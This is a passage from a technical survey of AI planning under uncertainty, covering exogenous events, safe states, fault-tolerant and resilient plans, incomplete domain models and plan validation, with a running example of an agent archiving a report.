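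Kvarnström and Doherty list four assumptions that a designer might make about attempting an action when something is wrong. They have very different consequences for a planner that needs a strong plan:

- *The attempt has no effect.* The failure outcome is the state in which the agent already was. As with the coconut, a strong plan then cannot use the action from that state.
- *The attempt has known effects.* The designer lists the resulting state, as with the full disk, and the planner can look for a way to the goal from there.
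- *The attempt has unknown effects, but only while the action lasts.* The designer must list every combination of values that the failure could produce. Ten yes-or-no variables give 1,024 combinations, and if even one of them is a dead end, a strong plan cannot use the action.
- *The attempt may start an unknown chain of events that continues afterwards.* The lists for later actions may then be wrong too, and no addition to the list for this action can correct them.

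A failure outcome therefore keeps a strong plan available mainly when the designer knows what failure does. Planners that allow for only a limited number of faults also need this knowledge. Kvarnström and Doherty assume it in their test case, in which three businessmen try to board a plane, one with a gun in his pocket and another drunk. The gun prevents boarding, drunkenness may prevent it, and a failed attempt has no effect. Kvarnström and Doherty also assume that they know every possible reason for failure. Their formalism should then predict that the sober, unarmed traveller boards, that the armed one stays at the airport, and that the drunk one may do either.

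Listing possible failures helps when the designer knows about them. Thielscher (1996), in *Causality and the Qualification Problem*, describes a car parked in a neighbourhood where somebody puts potatoes into tailpipes. Waiting there has two listed outcomes, one with a potato and one without. The later paper treats glue exposed to the air the same way, since it may or may not dry out. Thielscher's robot, Robbie, can then no longer assume that the glue will work, because an abnormality that is a listed outcome of an action has a cause. Robbie therefore has to allow for every listed outcome, as a strong plan does, and can assume away only the unlisted ones.

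### An expectation that the agent can withdraw

Default reasoning lets the agent expect a plan to succeed and withdraw that expectation later. The plan succeeds in every minimal scenario, but it may fail in other scenarios that fit all the facts. The expectation is therefore weaker than a strong plan's guarantee, which has no exceptions within the outcome model. McCarthy states that a conclusion from circumscription is correct only if the reasoner has taken all the relevant facts into account.

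McCarthy argues that it is reasonable to treat such a conclusion as certain in a puzzle, where by convention nothing exists beyond what the text and common knowledge imply. The solver can therefore take it as settled that there is no bridge, but somebody who met the six travellers at a real river would treat this as a hypothesis. McCarthy calls circumscription a "rule of inference" in puzzles and a "rule of conjecture" in life. A strong planner, like the puzzle solver, takes it as settled that its model includes every outcome, but this is only a hypothesis for the agent that carries out the plan.

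Such an agent benefits from being able to withdraw a conclusion. Lifschitz had suggested that, in a good theory of action, new observations should only add to the theory's predictions about what the agent will observe. Thielscher disagrees, because an agent that meets an unexpected obstacle should give up some of its assumptions. In *Addressing the Qualification Problem in FLUX*, Martin and Thielscher built a planner on this principle for robots that diagnose a failure and then plan again.

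If the archiving agent reasoned by default and had a rule connecting the network with *move*, a notice that the network was down would make it stop expecting the report to arrive. The notice would not affect the proof of the strong plan, because the outcome model has no variable for the network.

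## How are events the agent does not cause brought into the model?

A planner can allow for changes that the agent does not cause if the designer describes them as *exogenous events*. In *Planning and Acting with Non-Deterministic Events*, Chrpa, Gemrot and Pilát (2020) write an event in the same form as an action, with preconditions, which determine when it can happen, and effects, which are the facts it makes true or false. When the preconditions hold, the event may or may not occur. The agent does not control which, and the model gives no probability for either.

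The main example is an autonomous underwater vehicle that collects samples on a grid of cells while ships pass through. In one event, a ship runs over the vehicle and destroys it. This can happen when the ship is next to the vehicle's cell and able to move into it.

The agent and its environment take turns. The agent performs one action or waits. The environment then triggers any set of possible events, including none, as long as the events are *independent*. Events are independent if none of them changes a fact that another one needs or changes. Their order makes no difference, so the planner can ignore it.

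### Folding events into outcomes

Because of these turns, a planner can convert events into ordinary outcomes. Write $\gamma(s,a)$ for the state that action $a$ produces by itself, and $\gamma(s,E')$ for the state that follows when the events in the set $E'$ occur in $s$. The outcome model is then

$$R(s,a) = \{\, \gamma(\gamma(s,a),E') : E' \text{ is a set of independent events possible in } \gamma(s,a) \,\}$$

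The set $E'$ can be empty, so the list always includes the undisturbed result. The designer writes each event once, and the conversion formula adds it to every action after which it can occur. This protects against forgetting the event for some of those actions, which could happen if the designer listed outcomes by hand.

The number of outcomes grows very quickly, however. If twenty independent events are possible after an action, they can combine in $2^{20}$ ways, more than a million. Chrpa and Karpas, in *On Verifying Linear Execution Strategies in Planning Against Nature* (2024), explain why this is worse than ordinary nondeterminism. A nondeterministic action has a few outcomes of its own, whereas ships can move after anything the vehicle does, including waiting. At every step, the planner has to consider every combination of positions the ships could reach.

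### Another user fills the disk

Suppose another user of the archive may fill the disk between the agent's *purge* and its second *move*. The designer adds an event whose precondition is that the disk has space and whose effect is that the disk is full. The agent can see when the event has happened.

*Purge* now has two listed outcomes, "space free" and "disk full". "Space free" still has a distance of 1, because the agent moves the report before the other user gets another turn. The distance of "disk full" has to satisfy

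$$d(\text{disk full}) = 1 + \max(1,\ d(\text{disk full}))$$

As with the coconut, no finite number does. The start has no finite distance either, because its first *move* may reveal a full disk. There is no strong plan, only a strong-cyclic one that purges and moves again as often as necessary. It relies on fairness, which here means the other user does not refill the disk after every purge.

The designer gave the planner the same outcome model earlier by allowing for a purge that frees nothing. Whether the purge failed or somebody undid it doesn't affect the search for a plan.

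Strict turns also leave out the possibility that the other user could fill the disk while the report is still copying, because the model treats the whole *move* as a single turn that nothing can interrupt. *Acting in Dynamic Environments*, by Chrpa, Rytíř and Horčík, compares five models of how an agent and its environment interact. It starts from an earlier scheme, in which the agent's actions simply alternate with events, and calls it "a considerable oversimplification". In one of its examples, a game, a hero can disarm traps. If turns alternate, a trap can kill the hero on entering the room, even though the rules promise the hero a chance to disarm it first. Letting actions and events happen together fixes this, but the designer must then specify which one prevails in every conflict. In the archive, the designer would have to decide what is left of a half-copied report.

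### Moving between safe states

Planning for every combination of events is usually too slow, and ignoring events until they interfere can destroy the vehicle. Chrpa, Gemrot and Pilát therefore plan with ordinary sequences of actions, but let the agent stop only where events cannot destroy it.

They call a state *safe* if no sequence of events alone can turn it into a dead end. For example, the vehicle is safe in a cell that no ship can enter, however long it stays there. *Algorithms for Deciding the Safety of States in Fully Observable Non-deterministic Problems* (2026) instead defines a state as safe if some policy guarantees that the agent, starting there, avoids a given set of failures. A vehicle that is in a ship's path but still has time to leave would be safe only in the second sense.

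To get from one safe state to another, the vehicle may have to cross cells that ships can enter. It crosses them with a *robust plan*, a fixed sequence of actions that succeeds whichever events occur along the way. Checking every combination of events would bring back the original problem, so the planner uses a conservative shortcut. At each step it tracks one set of facts that events might have made true by then and another set, $p_-$, of facts that events might have made false. It assumes that an event can occur if its preconditions might be true, and it allows an action only if none of the action's preconditions is in $p_-$. Any plan that passes is robust, but the shortcut also rejects some robust plans because it can assume that facts hold together when they never could.

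The planner first looks for a single robust plan that leads to the goal. If it finds one, the agent follows it. Often there is none, because the ships could be in more places with every step, so robust plans tend to be short. The planner then looks for a *reference plan*, a route to the goal that ignores events but stays close to safe states. An action is safe if it always leaves the agent in a safe state. The planner uses a budget of credits to limit how many unsafe actions can occur in a row. Each unsafe action uses one credit, the agent can't take one when it has no credits left, and a safe action restores the full budget. The planner starts with a budget of one credit and raises it until it finds a plan or reaches a preset maximum.

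Once it has a reference plan, the agent repeats the following steps until it reaches the goal:

1. The agent finds the longest stretch at the front of the reference plan that it can complete whatever events occur and that ends in a safe state. It carries out that stretch.
2. If there is no such stretch, it looks for a robust detour to the next safe state on the plan and follows that.
3. If there is no detour either, it waits for one turn.
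4. It observes the new state and starts again with what is left of the plan.

In one test problem, the vehicle's route crosses a ship's path twice. The vehicle reaches the first crossing in five steps and the ship would need eight, so the vehicle goes straight through. By the second crossing, the ship has had enough time to get there, so the vehicle stops in a safe cell, checks the ship's position, and finds a robust detour behind it. The detour works because the ship can only move forwards.

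An agent that starts in a safe state is in a safe state again at the end of every round. This does not guarantee that the agent reaches the goal, whereas a strong plan does.

### Test results

Chrpa and colleagues tested the method on six problems with the underwater vehicle and six based on the computer game Perestroika. In the game, an agent collects items on a grid where some platforms are solid and others shrink, disappear and later return at full size. The agent dies if the platform it is on disappears.

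They compared the method with three others. Two ignore events when planning; one of these replans when the next action is impossible, and the other replans whenever an event occurs. The third, their own earlier method, estimates the minimum number of steps in which events could produce a dead end, and heads for the nearest safe state when that number falls below two. They ran each method 100 times on each problem, and the table gives the lowest and highest number of successful runs.

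| Method | Underwater vehicle | Perestroika |
|---|---|---|
| Plan again when the next action is impossible | 49 to 98 | 1 to 24 |
| Plan again after every event | 47 to 93 | 0 to 15 |
| Leave dangerous states | 80 to 100 | 83 to 100 |
| Move between safe states | 100 | 100 |

On ten of the twelve problems, the agent that replanned after every event succeeded less often than the one that replanned only when it was blocked. Both agents kept planning without considering what the ships or platforms might do next.

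The researchers also incorporated the events into action outcomes and gave the problems to PRP, a planner for nondeterministic actions. It solved the smallest vehicle problem in 987 seconds and none of the other eleven within the 1,800-second limit. The safe-state method spent an average of 0.41 seconds planning on the smallest problem.

The perfect scores come from simulations in which ships and platforms did only what the event list allowed. They confirm that the method works within its model and that it is fast enough to use. The method also depends on domain experts to specify which states are safe.

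An agent can get stuck even within the model, for example when it must cross three shrinking platforms in a row. No robust plan exists, because the last platform may vanish just as the agent steps on it. A strong-cyclic plan does exist, in which the agent steps onto the first platform, checks the other two, and goes back if they look too small. The safe-state method cannot find this plan, so the agent waits forever on solid ground.

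The archive agent could get stuck in the same way. All its states are safe, since no listed event destroys the report. Suppose the disk is full, the agent purges it, and the other user refills it. The next action, *move*, is now impossible, and there is no robust detour, because the other user could undo a second purge. The agent waits, but no event in the model will free any space, whereas the simple retrying plan would have purged the disk again.

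### Later work with different assumptions

In 2021, Chrpa, Pilát and Med, in *On Eventual Applicability of Plans in Dynamic Environments with Cyclic Phenomena*, tried to establish, before the agent starts, that it will not get stuck. They kept the turns and the independent events, and explicitly assumed that the environment is fair. They also required that, as long as the agent does not interfere, other events can reverse any event that occurs. Ships that sail back and forth meet this requirement. Waiting then never makes things worse, because any arrangement of ships possible now will still be possible later, and fairness ensures that a favourable one eventually occurs.

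The planner accepts a crossing only if some arrangement of ships would make it robust, meaning that every event that could block a step or destroy the vehicle is too many turns away to happen in time. In one small example, a ship wanders up and down the middle column of a three-by-three grid. A vehicle waiting to cross through the centre can wait for ever, because the ship is always in the centre or next to it. A vehicle crossing along the bottom row only has to wait until the ship is at the top. Both routes include one unsafe step, so the 2020 method's budget does not distinguish between them.

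The new method solved all 16 test problems, while the 2020 method solved five, got stuck on eight and found no plan in time for three. The researchers chose problems that the new method could solve in principle, so the comparison shows what the old method lacked but not how often such problems arise. Waiting can also take a long time. In one problem, a plan of 29 actions took 136 steps on average. The archive would qualify only if the designer added an event in which other users delete files, because only the agent's own *purge* frees disk space.

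Independence is also a strong assumption, since a fast ship may make several moves while the vehicle makes one. In *On Verifying Linear Execution Strategies*, Chrpa and Karpas drop it but keep fairness, allowing any finite sequence of events between two actions. Their agent follows a fixed sequence of actions and waits for a condition before each one, such as the ship having left. The sequence works if, after each action, events can still bring about the state that the next action needs, whatever has happened in the meantime.

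This approach gives up some flexibility. If a ship drops an object in a random cell, no fixed sequence of actions can fetch it, although an agent that chose its route after the drop could. The program that checks the sequences also rejects some that would work. However, planning and checking together took at most 0.24 seconds per problem. PRP solved only three of ten comparable problems within 15 minutes, even though it had to allow for only one event per turn.

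*On Verifying and Generating Robust Plans for Planning Tasks with Exogenous Events*, published later in 2024 by Chrpa and Karpas, also drops the fairness assumption. A robust plan must succeed even if events occur in the worst possible order, and the agent cannot wait for a good moment, but it does not need to observe the events while it acts. To check a plan, Chrpa and Karpas treat the events as the moves of an opponent trying to make one of the agent's actions impossible. If an ordinary planner proves that no sequence of events lets the opponent succeed, the plan is robust. The plan "purge, then move" is not robust, because a single event that fills the disk after the purge makes the move impossible.

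Few plans pass such a strict test. A vehicle on the surface can no longer cross a corridor that a ship can reach, however far away the ship is. When Chrpa and Karpas made 18 plans without regard to events, only eight were robust, mostly because the vehicles in those eight did not need to cross a corridor. Checking whether a plan is robust is also PSPACE-complete, so no known algorithm is fast in every case. Chrpa and Karpas therefore offer a quicker check that ignores how events use things up. It treats a ship with fuel for two moves as if it could sail for ever, so it rejects some robust plans.

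In *On Generating Robust Plans and Linear Execution Strategies in Planning Against Nature* (2025), Chrpa and Karpas based the waiting strategies that assume fairness on these worst-case plans. They then removed the weakness of the quicker check in *Complete and Optimal Robust Planning Against Nature* (2026). At each step, their new planner works out which variables events could have changed, and runs a separate search for the doubtful ones. Given enough time, it finds a robust plan whenever one exists. They tested it on 12 problems with ships that run out of fuel and dogs on leashes of fixed length. The older method declared all of them unsolvable, but only three were. The correct answers took longer. On the hardest fuel problem, the better version of the new planner needed about 97 seconds, while the older method gave its wrong answer in less than a tenth of a second.

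### Events missing from the list

Allowing events to occur in any order, or in the worst order, does not protect the agent from an event the designer left out. *Acting in Dynamic Environments* explicitly assumes that the agent has full knowledge of the events that might occur. An agent may be able to explain a surprise afterwards by inferring a hidden event, but its plan is robust to that event only if the plan already allowed for it.

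Modelers are tempted to list few events, as they are with outcomes, because adding an event can make a robust plan fail but can never make a plan robust. If the planner includes events in the outcomes of actions, each additional independent event can also double the number of combinations.

Chrpa's lecture slides, *Planning and Acting in Dynamic Environments*, describe real missions that preceded this research, including a mine-hunting exercise with three underwater vehicles in Leixões harbour in Porto. The system allowed for users adding tasks, vehicles running late, failed tasks and poor communication. When one vehicle's depth sensor failed during a mission, the system reassigned its tasks to another vehicle, which completed them. Under "Issues we didn't consider", Chrpa lists events such as passing ships, as well as currents and obstacles, and ends the list with an ellipsis.

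The later models include the ships, but none of the vehicle models described here includes currents as events. A cell outside the shipping corridors counts as safe partly because no listed event can move the vehicle out of it. If a current can carry the vehicle from that cell into a corridor, the cell is not safe, and a vehicle using the 2020 or 2021 methods may wait there.

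## Can a plan allow for faults and effects the designer is unsure of?

Designers often know that an action can fail but expect failures to be rare, or they suspect that part of a model is wrong. If they add all these possibilities to the outcome lists, the planner usually finds no strong plan. They can instead limit the number of faults that the plan has to handle, or mark the doubtful entries in the model and ask for a plan that works in most of the versions of the model that may be true.

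### A budget of faults

Jensen, Veloso and Bryant (2004) observe in *Fault Tolerant Planning* that real actions usually have one predictable result unless something breaks, and that hardly any action is certain to succeed. They therefore give each action a *primary effect*, its normal result, and *secondary effects*, the possible results of a fault. An *n-fault-tolerant plan* reaches the goal in every execution with at most $n$ faults. For example, a twin-engined aircraft is tolerant of one fault because it can recover from the loss of one engine, but perhaps not of both.

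An ordinary strong planner can find such a plan if the state includes a counter $f$ of the faults so far. Write $p(s,a)$ for the primary effect of action $a$ in state $s$, and $F(s,a)$ for the set of states that a fault may produce. The outcome model with the counter is

$$R_n((s,f),a) = \begin{cases} \{(p(s,a),f)\} \cup \{(s',f+1) : s' \in F(s,a)\} & \text{if } f < n \\ \{(p(s,a),f)\} & \text{if } f = n \end{cases}$$

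Once the counter reaches $n$, actions have only their primary effects. A strong plan for this model is exactly an $n$-fault-tolerant plan for the original problem.

In the archive example, the designer can treat a dropped connection as a fault that leaves the report where it was. The first *move* then needs two primary effects, because finding the disk full is an ordinary outcome, not a fault. Jensen and colleagues' definition allows only one, but Domshlak (2013), in a paper also called *Fault Tolerant Planning*, extends it to cover such cases. The worst-case distances below assume that faults can occur only in *move*.

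| State | No faults left | One fault left | Two faults left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Space free | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Disk full | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Start | 3 | 4 | 5 |

Each fault in the budget adds one step to the worst case. Without a limit there is no strong plan, as before.

A budget limits how many faults occur, but not how much damage each one does. If a dropped connection destroys the only copy of the report, one fault leads to a dead end, so no plan exists even for $n = 1$.

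The assumption that only a limited number of faults will occur also suits accidents better than opponents, because an opponent who benefits from causing two faults has no reason to stop at two. Fault-tolerant planning goes back to Jensen's doctoral thesis (2003), *Efficient BDD-Based Planning for Non-Deterministic, Fault-Tolerant, and Adversarial Domains*, which uses separate algorithms for an environment that may be hostile and well informed.

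### One puncture or two

For the archive, the agent follows the same plan whatever the budget, and only the time limit changes. In an example by Domshlak, a larger budget changes the plan. A robot has to drive from location $x_1$ to $x_5$. The roads from $x_1$ to $x_2$ and $x_3$ are safe, but on every other road the robot may get a flat tyre, either before it leaves or on arrival. It starts without a spare and can pick up one at $x_2$ and one at $x_3$.

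- With a budget of no faults, the robot drives through $x_3$ and $x_4$ to $x_5$ and ignores the spares.
- With a budget of one, it takes the same route but picks up the spare at $x_3$.
- With a budget of two, it first drives to $x_2$ for a spare, returns to $x_1$, collects the second spare at $x_3$, and only then sets out on the dangerous roads.

No plan can tolerate three faults, because three punctures on the first dangerous road would use up both spares and leave the robot stranded.

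The value of a larger budget depends on how often faults occur. If each step of a 200-step run has an independent 0.1% chance of a fault, a budget of one fault raises the chance of staying within the guarantee from about 82% to 98.3%, and a budget of two raises it to 99.9%. Broken glass on the road would lower these chances, because a robot that has had one puncture is then more likely to have another.

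Domshlak proves that if every action has a normal effect and some plan tolerates $n$ faults, then there is also a plan that tolerates $n$ faults and chooses each action from the current state alone, so the agent does not need to count faults. An instruction for an agent that has had few faults must already allow for many more, so it also works when fewer faults are still possible.

### Finding fault-tolerant plans

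Jensen and colleagues point out that making an ordinary plan and then working out a recovery from every possible fault tests only one plan. If the agent cannot recover from a fault at, say, the seventh step, the planner has to find another route and test that one too, and it may have to repeat this many times.

They therefore build two policies together for the case of one fault. The agent follows the first until a fault occurs and the second afterwards. Working backwards from the goal, the planner adds an action to the first policy only if the second can already recover from all the action's faults, and extends the second only when it has to. In tests without search guidance, this method was about twice as fast as running a strong planner on the model with a counter. It does not always find the shortest plan. In one small example, its plan takes four steps in the worst case, although three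 would be enough.

One test problem was a model of Deep Space One, a NASA spacecraft. The original model contained four kinds of error, but Jensen and colleagues could keep only two because the spacecraft's electrical system lacked the necessary backups, so the guarantee applies only to those two kinds. They found this encouraging because it confirmed that tolerating even one fault is a demanding requirement and depends on redundancy in the system.

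Another problem came from a steel plant in Ghent, where cranes and tracks carry ladles of molten iron between five treatment machines. A failed movement along a track has no effect, so the agent can try again, but a machine that fails stays broken. After a breakdown, the plant is far from any state on the original route, which misled a planner that searched for both policies in the same direction. Only a version that searched for them separately, guided by an estimate of the distance to the start, performed well.

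Domshlak shows that the problem is easier in theory than strong planning if each action has only one primary effect. A program can follow the single fault-free run and, at each step, check the runs that would follow a fault. It stores only about one unfinished run for each fault in the budget. The problem is therefore PSPACE-complete, like ordinary planning, whereas strong planning is EXPTIME-complete. This advantage disappears when actions have two primary effects, as the first *move* does in the archive.

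Domshlak also converts the problem into ordinary planning, in which every action has one result. The converted problem has $n+1$ copies of the model's variables, one for each number of faults so far. When the planner applies an action in one copy, it also writes the result of a possible fault into the next copy, and it must bring that copy to the goal before returning to the earlier one.

Suppose a robot has one spare tyre and one road to drive, and the plan must allow for one fault. Driving in copy 0 brings the robot to the goal and creates a stranded robot with a flat tyre in copy 1. The planner then adds actions to change the tyre and drive in copy 1. The result is a plain sequence of actions, which a simple translation turns back into a plan with branches.

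Domshlak tested the conversion on 30 randomly generated road grids with ten spare tyres each. A planner for nondeterministic actions proved that 29 of them had no strong plan. With the conversion and a limit of ten minutes, an ordinary planner either found a plan or proved that none exists for all 30 grids with a budget of one fault, 27 with two and 28 with four. The nondeterministic planner, working directly on the model with a counter, settled 8, 5 and 3 grids for the same budgets.

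### Failures that change nothing

A designer who uses secondary effects still has to describe the result of every fault. In *Action-Failure Resilient Planning*, Aineto, Gaudenzi and colleagues (2023) avoid this by assuming that a failed action changes nothing and that the agent cannot use it again. They have in mind failures such as a road closed by an accident or a filling station with no fuel.

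They define a state as *$k$-resilient* by working through the possible failures:

1. A state is 0-resilient if an ordinary plan leads from it to the goal.
2. A goal state is $k$-resilient for every $k$.
3. Any other state is $k$-resilient if it has an action that leads, when it succeeds, to another $k$-resilient state, and if the original state would still be $(k-1)$-resilient without that action.

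In one example, a traveller goes from A to G by road, rail and air. At D, the traveller can take a car or a train to G, or drive to F and take a train from there. If any two of these connections fail, a route remains, so D is 2-resilient. At F there is only the train to G, so F is 0-resilient. The plan to drive from A through B and D to G tolerates two failures, whereas a plan to fly to C, drive to E and fly on to G tolerates only one.

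Aineto and colleagues built a planner called RESPLAN, which repeatedly calls an ordinary planner to prove that states are or are not resilient. They compared it with two planners for nondeterministic actions, MyND and FOND-SAT, on 136 problems with a limit of 30 minutes each. The table shows how many problems each planner found a plan for.

| Failures allowed | RESPLAN | MyND | FOND-SAT |
|---|---|---|---|
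| 1 | 85 | 19 | 13 |
| 2 | 41 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 21 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 9 | 0 | 0 |

All the plans that tolerate three or four failures come from 30 problems that the researchers made for the purpose, with plenty of spare vehicles or robot arms. The other 106 problems came from planning competitions, and no planner found a plan for any of them that tolerates more than two failures. MyND was somewhat better than RESPLAN at proving that no plan exists. With four failures allowed, MyND proved this for 15 problems and RESPLAN for nine.

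Resilient planning covers failures whose causes nobody foresaw, as long as the failed action changes nothing. A missing permission, a power cut or a locked file can prevent a *move*, provided the report stays where it was. But this still assumes a particular effect, so it doesn't cover a *move* that leaves half a report in the archive.

The ban on retrying suits a missing permission, but it makes the guarantee stricter than the archive agent needs for a dropped connection. *Move* is the agent's only way to put the report into the archive, so the archive plan does not tolerate one failure in this sense. To do so, it would need a second route, such as sending the report over another network.

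Aineto and colleagues suggest that designers could also choose between models of the same problem by preferring the one with more resilient plans. This could favor an inaccurate model, because a map that shows a road that doesn't exist may have more resilient plans than an accurate map.

### Any finite number of faults

Before planning starts, the designer has to choose how many faults a plan must tolerate. Camacho and McIlraith, in *Strong-Cyclic Planning when Fairness is Not a Valid Assumption*, look instead for plans that work after any finite number of faults. From any state the agent may get into under such a *normative* plan, it reaches the goal if all its later actions have their primary effects. It therefore reaches the goal once the last fault has occurred.

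An example with two toy blocks shows how normative plans differ from ordinary strong-cyclic plans. Block A is on block B, and the goal is to have A on the table. A gripper that picks up A may drop it on the table by accident. An ordinary strong-cyclic plan may have the gripper pick up A and put it back on B repeatedly until it drops A. Fairness guarantees that this plan succeeds, but only because of a fault. A normative plan has the gripper pick up A and put it on the table.

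Searching for normative plans usually took two to three times as long as searching for ordinary strong-cyclic plans on the harder problems in a set of 14 with more blocks. The archive's retrying plan is normative if dropped connections are the only faults and leave the report intact. It has no limit on the number of steps, since the connection may drop any finite number of times. Like a plan with a budget, it also depends on a correct description of what each fault does.

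### Marking the doubtful parts of a model

Sometimes a designer does not know what an action normally does. Nguyen, Kambhampati and Do (2011), in *Synthesizing Robust Plans under Incomplete Domain Models*, let the designer mark any of an action's preconditions, *additions* (facts it makes true) or *deletions* (facts it makes false) as merely possible. For instance, if a robot's gripper may have an internal defect that prevents it from lifting heavy balls, the designer adds "the ball is light" as a possible precondition of picking up a ball. Similarly, Pereira and Meneguzzi (2018), in *Heuristic Approaches for Goal Recognition in Incomplete Domain Models*, mention a gas cooker that may require the user to press a spark button.

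Each mark is either right or wrong, so $K$ marks give $2^K$ complete models, called *completions*. The designer can give each mark a weight, which is the probability that the precondition or effect is real, and the default is one half. If the marks are independent, multiplying the weights gives the probability of each completion $D_i$. The *robustness* of a plan $\pi$ is the total probability of the completions in which it reaches the goal:

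$$R(\pi) = \sum_{i\,:\,\pi \text{ reaches the goal in } D_i} \Pr(D_i)$$

A marked effect turns out the same way every time, unlike a nondeterministic one. If the gripper is defective, every attempt to pick up a heavy ball will fail, so an agent gains nothing by trying again. It needs another method that does not depend on the same doubtful entry.

### Three marks worked out by hand

An example by Nguyen and colleagues with two abstract actions translates easily to the archive. The agent first performs *move* and then *sync*, a program that copies certain folders to the archive. The designer is unsure about three things:

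- *Move* may require a write permission, which the agent does not have.
- *Sync* may add the report to the archive.
- *Sync* may cancel write permissions.

Three marks give $2^3 = 8$ completions. The third mark makes no difference to this plan, because the agent has no permission that it could lose and does not move anything after *sync*. Each row of the table therefore covers two completions.

| *Move* needs permission | *Sync* copies the report | Result | Share with equal weights | Share if the first weight is 0.9 |
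|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | archived by *sync* | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| Yes | No | not archived | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| No | Yes | archived by *move* | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| No | No | archived by *move* | 0.25 | 0.05 |

With equal weights, the plan's robustness is 0.75. If the designer thinks it 90% likely that *move* requires the permission, the robustness falls to 0.55.

Both figures assume that an impossible action changes nothing and that the agent goes on to the next action. In the traditional version of this planning language, a plan fails as soon as one of its actions is impossible. Under that rule, the first row also counts as a failure, and the robustness is 0.5 with equal weights and 0.1 with the higher weight. So here too, the designer has to know what a failed action does.

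### Tests with marked models

Nguyen and colleagues turn each mark into a hidden fact that is true or false from the start, and pass the problem to a planner that handles uncertain starting states. In one test, robots load heavy containers onto trucks in two cities. For each manufacturer, there is a 70% chance that none of its robots can lift the containers; otherwise, all of them can. A plan that uses robots from $k$ manufacturers has a robustness of $1 - 0.7^k$, which is 0.30 for one manufacturer, 0.51 for two and 0.83 for five.

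When five manufacturers were available, the planner needed 48 actions for a robustness of 0.3 and 66 for a robustness of 0.4, and its running time rose from about 246 to 551 seconds. At 0.4 it used robots from all five manufacturers, though fewer would have been enough, because it did not penalize extra actions. In another test, satellites carried instruments whose lenses might be defective. The planner failed to find a plan with a robustness of 0.7 within 15 minutes, although one existed. It also had trouble when the researchers placed the marks at random, because there were fewer ways to make a plan more robust by adding actions.

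*Planning and Acting in Incomplete Domains* (Weber and Bryce, 2011) describes DeFault, a planner that tracks the reasons a plan might fail. DeFault starts with the most favourable completion of the domain, in which no possible precondition applies and every possible addition occurs. A plan that fails there fails in every completion, so the planner can discard it. For each remaining plan, it builds a logical formula describing the completions in which the plan fails.

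One of their examples has five marks and hence 32 completions. The plan consists of actions $a$, $b$ and $c$, and it fails in any of three cases:

- $a$ has a precondition that does not hold.
- $a$ deletes a fact that $b$ needs.
- $b$ deletes a fact and $c$ turns out to need it.

The first two cases depend on one mark each and the third on two, while the fifth mark is irrelevant. With equal weights, the share of completions in which the plan fails is

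$$1 - \tfrac{1}{2} \cdot \tfrac{1}{2} \cdot \left(1 - \tfrac{1}{4}\right) = \tfrac{13}{16}$$

or 26 of the 32. Counting completions becomes expensive when there are many marks, so DeFault can instead count the smallest combinations of errors that would make the plan fail. This example has two single errors and one pair. Weber and Bryce found that DeFault performed best when it counted these combinations. An agent that used DeFault's plans also failed less often, replanned less and took fewer actions than one that ignored the marks.

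A plan with a robustness of 1 works in every completion, so its guarantee is much like a strong plan's. Nguyen and colleagues assume that one of the completions is the true model, which can be true only if the designer has marked every wrong entry. If the designer never suspected that *move* replaces an older file of the same name, no completion contains this effect, and a plan with a robustness of 1 can still destroy last year's report.

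Marking every possible precondition and effect would not solve the problem either. With ten facts and five actions, each fact could be a possible precondition, addition and deletion of each action, which gives 150 marks and $2^{150}$ completions. Few plans would work in more than a tiny share of them. The completions would still leave out the older file if none of the ten facts described it.

### A probability for results nobody described

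A designer can also reserve some probability for results that the model does not describe. In *Learning Symbolic Models of Stochastic Domains*, Pasula, Zettlemoyer and Kaelbling (2011) describe a program that learns the effects of actions from examples. They tested it in a physics simulation where a robot gripper stacks blocks of different sizes. The gripper is unreliable, and piles sometimes fall over. The blocks can then land in so many ways that listing each arrangement as a separate outcome would be of little use.

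A learned rule gives probabilities for a few described outcomes and for a *noise outcome*, which covers any other result. The learning program balances how well its rules explain the examples against how complicated the rules are, so it leaves a rare result to the noise outcome if describing that result would make a rule much longer and explain only a few more examples.

Suppose the archive agent had learned that, when there is space on the disk, *move* has a 97% chance of archiving the report, a 1% chance of leaving it in place, and a 2% chance of doing something else. The agent could then estimate that one attempt succeeds at least 97% of the time, if future conditions resemble those in the examples. *PRADA*, a planner described in *Planning with Noisy Probabilistic Relational Rules* (2014), uses rules with noise to make such estimates. It samples sequences of actions and estimates the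 expected reward of each.

The same rule cannot support a strong plan, because a strong planner needs the set of states that may follow *move*, and the noise outcome does not specify one. If the planner takes "something else" to mean any state, the action is useless to it. If the planner ignores the noise outcome, it may find a strong plan, but the guarantee does not cover results that occur about 2% of the time.

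A poor vocabulary can make the noise outcome larger than necessary. Descriptions of toy blocks traditionally record which block is on which, whether a block is clear and what the gripper holds. Rules in these terms cannot easily express that tall stacks are more likely to fall. Pasula and colleagues therefore let the program define new concepts, such as the height of a stack, and use them in its rules. The program builds these concepts only from facts the agent already observes, so it could not have given the traffic lights at Smith's junction a concept of a waiting cyclist.

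## How is a hand-written planning model checked against the system it describes?

A budget of faults or a set of marks covers only the gaps in the model that the designer already suspects. To find other gaps, the designer has to check the model before an agent relies on it.

Engineers divide such checks into verification and validation. Pecheur, in *Verification and Validation of Autonomy Software at NASA*, gives the usual short definitions: verification means checking that a system "does things right", and validation that it "does the right things". With planning models the two are easy to confuse, because there are three separate things to check:

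- *The plan is correct in the model.* In the archive example, every listed outcome of each chosen action brings the agent closer to "archived".
- *The model has the properties its author intended.* For instance, the agent can purge the disk only after finding it full.
- *The model fits the real system.* Everything that can really happen after a *move* is on the list for *move*.

The archive plan is correct in its model, and the model has the properties its author wanted, even though it omits the dropped connection. Only a comparison with the real archive can reveal an outcome that the model leaves out.

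### Is the plan correct in the model?

Howey, Long and Fox (2004), in *VAL*, describe a program that checks plans automatically. They first built it for the third International Planning Competition, whose entrants produced more than 5,000 plans. According to *The Automatic Validation Tool for PDDL2.1* (Howey and Long, 2003), the competition began by defining exactly what statements in its planning language meant. This gave everyone the same definition of a valid plan, which a program could apply.

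VAL steps through a plan, checking that each action is applicable and computing the state that results, then checks that the goal holds at the end. This is useful even when a planner produced the plan, because planners are complicated and can have bugs. Checking a strong plan is also much easier than finding one. For the archive, a program can check the plan in one pass through the table of distances.

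Howey and colleagues later extended VAL to handle effects that build up continuously, because some problems cannot be described accurately with sudden changes alone. Designers can therefore write more accurate models, but VAL cannot check whether a model matches the system it describes. If the designer lists success as the only outcome of squeezing a report onto a full disk, VAL will accept a plan that relies on that action.

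### Does the model have the properties its author intended?

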